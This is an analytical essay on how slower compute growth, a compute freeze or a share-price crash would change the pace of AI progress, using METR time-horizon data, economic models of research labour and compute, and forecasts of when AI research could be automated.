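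In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's account of the November tests, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), suggests that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. Allowing for uncertainty in how long people needed for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

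One explanation for the faster growth is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. It began as a small part of training, so developers could increase the compute for it much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. Progress had not slowed by November. If the explanation is right, though, some of the recent pace came from shifting compute to reinforcement learning from other uses, which developers can do only once.

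OpenAI's July 2026 spending plan implies that its compute will grow about 2.1-fold a year after 2026, down from fourfold before. The effect on its models' time horizon depends on whether compute and the time horizon still grow at about the same rate, as they used to. More recently, the time horizon has grown tenfold a year while OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold, a ratio of ln(10) / ln(4) ≈ 1.7 between the growth rates. The table shows results for ratios of 1 and 1.7, starting from a time horizon of one working week at the end of November 2026.

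| OpenAI's compute from 2027 | Month-long tasks, recent ratio | Month-long tasks, older ratio | Year-long tasks, recent ratio | Year-long tasks, older ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows fourfold a year | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| Grows 2.1-fold, as in the July plan | Early 2028 | Late 2028 | Early 2030 | Early 2032 |
| Grows 1.3-fold, with flat spending | Early 2030 | Early 2032 | Late 2035 | Late 2041 |

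AI would now reach month-long tasks as late as about 2033 only if OpenAI's spending stopped growing almost immediately, and only under the older ratio. Flat spending would still delay year-long tasks by seven to twelve years.

These dates are for self-contained software tasks that a computer can score. Much ordinary work is different, and AI does worse at it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on METR's tests with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the test-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend. So a model might complete month-long benchmark tasks years before it could reliably do a month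 of real work.

### Compute or researchers

The proportional rule assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, an assumption Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. If enough researchers could find better algorithms without more experiments, slower computing growth would slow AI progress less.

They tested this by adding labour, L, to the second equation. Research input becomes E^0.33 × L^0.67, so a 1% increase in staff raises it twice as much as a 1% increase in experimental compute. OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, halving compute growth lowers time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding labour changes the result so little because staff numbers grow slowly and because training compute also affects the time horizon directly.

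But AI can increase the supply of research labour much faster than hiring does. Suppose AI systems made a laboratory's effective workforce grow tenfold a year while its compute stayed constant. The time horizon would then grow at a rate of

0.454 × 0.95 × 0.67 × ln(10) ≈ 0.67

and would double about once a year without any new chips. The assumption that compute is the limit was fairly safe while people did the research, and it is much less safe now.

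The best evidence that this is changing comes from Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying the company's performance data, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

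The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. Including models from other laboratories lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR gave AI credit for progress that also needed more experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

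software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A company whose researchers become twice as productive has a strong reason to double their compute too, because otherwise their ideas would have to wait for it. If it does, progress becomes twice as fast, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase. Multiplying METR's 80% by that 55% gives AI a share of about 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. With constant compute, the same doubling of labour would have made progress only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast.

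Other estimates also suggest that raising labour productivity alone would speed up AI progress less than proportionally. In a July note, a METR researcher guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research and development (METR (2026)), almost exactly what Greenblatt's formula gives. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates a smaller effect, with a best guess that a fourfold speed-up of labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast.

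METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the effect on labour directly in a small experiment. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or its successor, Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that adjusts AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment covered only one task, which didn't involve training a frontier model. By the two formulas above, the same speed-up across all research would make progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast if compute stayed the same.

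Google DeepMind's experience fits the view that compute still matters a great deal. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's contribution grew during the autumn, but neither is detailed enough to separate that contribution from the effect of the extra compute.

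### Whether AI researchers could manage with the chips they have

Some researchers think AI could keep improving quickly even if the computing stock never grew again. Once AI systems can do all AI research, better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or better ones, and they improve the software further. Economists describe the strength of this loop by r, the number of times software doubles each time total research effort doubles.

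Each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1, in which case progress on a fixed stock of computing gradually fades. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimates a roughly 60% chance that progress would speed up, at least at first. If r were 1.2, each doubling would take about 11% less time than the last. Forethought estimates that software could become a million to ten million billion times more efficient before reaching its limits, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

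The version of Whitfill's model that includes labour gives a different answer. With experimental compute fixed, the return to labour alone is 0.95 × 0.67 ≈ 0.64. Because this is well below 1, extra researchers would still help, but each doubling of software would take longer than the last. Most of the disagreement is about how far clever researchers can make up for limited experiments by choosing them better, running them on smaller models or getting more information out of each one.

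AI systems that do research also need chips, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running these systems and running experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress would be fastest with 55% of research chips running AI researchers and 45% running experiments. If better software then doubled the research labour each chip could provide, progress would be 1.46 times as fast, the same as with any other doubling of labour.

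The formula may overstate how much extra labour would speed up progress, because it allows labour to replace compute without limit. It implies that a thousand times more labour would make progress 45 times as fast, even if every researcher were waiting for the same few experiments to finish. In the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, extra programming can raise research effort at most fifteenfold unless compute also grows. Neither model has been tested directly, because nobody has yet run a laboratory with abundant AI labour and a fixed supply of chips.

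### A freeze and a tenfold cut

Forecasters have used the AI Futures Model to estimate how a freeze in compute would affect AI progress. With the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's makers, used before the Anthropic findings, AI could replace an AI company's programmers in 2030. It would reach superintelligence, meaning it would be far better than the best people at everything, 1.3 years later. If the compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the first milestone moves to 2039, which is twelve years after the freeze begins instead of three, so progress would be about four times slower.

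The main steps in that result are fairly simple. In the model, ten times as much experimental compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. A hundred times as many programmers raise it only two- or threefold. At the rates at which laboratories have been adding both, compute provides about 70% of the growth in research effort, so without it that growth falls to about 30% of its old rate. Software progress doesn't drop immediately, because researchers still have all the compute they had before. It slows over several years and averages about half its normal rate. If about half of AI progress normally comes from software and the other half from larger training runs, which have stopped growing, then overall progress falls to

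½ × ½ = ¼

of its old pace.

A later freeze would delay the first milestone less, because laboratories would already have more chips and be closer to the goal. If compute stopped growing at the start of 2029, AI would replace the programmers in early 2031, after 2.2 years instead of 1.2. Getting from there to superintelligence would still take about four years instead of 1.3, because more AI programmers would be sharing the same compute for experiments.

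Another calculation compares a freeze with a tenfold cut. In both cases the laboratory's compute then stays constant, but in the second it first loses nine tenths of the chips it uses for training, experiments and AI researchers. Progress after the cut is about six times slower than after the freeze, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. At first it is ten times slower. It then partly recovers, because the laboratory still has its best model and keeps improving its software. In the long run the slowdown is approximately

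10^((e + β) / (1 + β))

where e is about 0.4, since ten times the compute gives 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5 times the research effort, and β again measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If they never got harder, the slowdown would be only the 2.5-fold loss of effort. If they got harder extremely fast, it would be the full tenfold. A β of 1.7 gives the median of six.

The slowdown is larger than 2.5 because a laboratory with a tenth of the chips needs much better software to reach the same capability, and the better software gets, the harder it is to improve. The calculation treats training as a single continuous run, so it leaves out the time laboratories sometimes spend starting again from scratch, which would take ten times longer on a tenth of the chips.

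An ordinary crash would be much more like a freeze in computing than a tenfold loss, because bankruptcies mostly move chips to new owners. A tenfold loss is more plausible for a single laboratory that can't pay for the computing it rents, or for all laboratories under a strict treaty.

These results are best taken as rough ratios, since the model's estimate of how compute affects research effort is based partly on AI researchers' guesses. The model also failed an important test in 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's findings that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 by November. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had put the chance of such a speedup below 4%. The model probably overestimates the harm from a freeze if it underestimates what AI labour can do.

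### What a crash in AI shares would change

A share-price crash would affect AI progress indirectly, through several steps that might not all happen. Lower prices would make it harder for young companies to raise money, and those without revenue might close. Lower prices would also be evidence that investors expected AI to become useful later than they had thought. Some forecasters therefore think a crash would modestly delay the expected arrival of advanced AI.

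AI is arguably unusually sensitive to a crash in investment. Smartphones kept improving through years when Apple had more cash than it could use, so a change in investment would have made little difference to them. AI has improved because investors paid for exponential growth in both compute and the number of researchers. A crash could stop that growth even if nobody lost any knowledge.

The usual reply is that companies can keep investing even when their shares fall a long way, especially if most of their money comes from steady businesses such as advertising. Companies did so in autumn 2026. Orders already placed would also delay the effect of a spending cut on research, perhaps by a year or two, and the models released in the meantime could bring investors back. This reply is weaker now that the hyperscalers borrow than it was when they could pay for everything from their own cash flow.

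A laboratory could also hide part of a slowdown for a time by changing how it uses its chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that final training runs use only a tenth of research compute. Raising that to a fifth would double training compute and reduce experimental compute by 11%. By their formula, the time horizon would be about 30% longer than without the change. The laboratory can make that change only once or twice, and it would run fewer experiments to improve later models. An impressive model released a year after a crash would therefore be weak evidence that the crash had done no harm.

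### What would slow and what would continue

Slower computing growth would limit the largest training runs first, because laboratories short of money would use more of their chips to serve paying customers. Researchers would also have to wait to test ideas that work only at large scale.

People could keep using existing models, probably at lower cost. A glut of chips would make them cheaper to rent, and better algorithms would let companies run or retrain a model of the same quality with less compute. Adoption also has plenty of room to grow without new models. METR points out that even a long time horizon on its tests doesn't mean AI can do a job, because the test tasks have clear instructions and suit someone new to the work, whereas most jobs involve other people and background knowledge. Companies could spend years reorganising their work around the AI of 2026.

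Smaller developers would still catch up with today's best models, but more slowly. If algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year, as they have recently, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute can match today's best model in a little under two years. If experimental compute stopped growing everywhere, the earlier illustration with β equal to 1 implies that this would take about seven years. A developer that obtained the leader's methods could do it sooner, which is one reason a slowdown at the frontier might narrow the gap between companies even as overall progress slowed.

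### Whether the stop comes before or after automation

A halt in computing growth would delay advanced AI most if it came while people still did the important parts of AI research. The number of researchers grows slowly, so progress would depend on compute, and Whitfill's proportional rule would be about right. If AI systems had already taken over the research, a halt would still slow progress, but the systems could use existing chips to look for better algorithms.

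Several forecasters now think that point is close. Lifland and colleagues expect AI in 2027 that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50%. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. If they are right, a slowdown that begins in 2028 or later, when spending growth will be hardest to sustain, would come too late to prevent automation.

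Other evidence, including Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google, suggests that full automation is further away. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain. The clearest gains are on tasks with checkable answers, which don't include deciding which experiments should get scarce compute.

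The timing of automation also depends on compute. In the AI Futures Model, a compute freeze in 2027 delayed the replacement of human programmers from 2030 to 2039, while a freeze in 2029 hardly delayed it. An early freeze would therefore keep AI research dependent on people for longer, and so more sensitive to the shortage of chips. The effect of a stall in spending depends on how its date compares with the date of automation, and a difference of a year or two in either could change the delay from about one year to nine.
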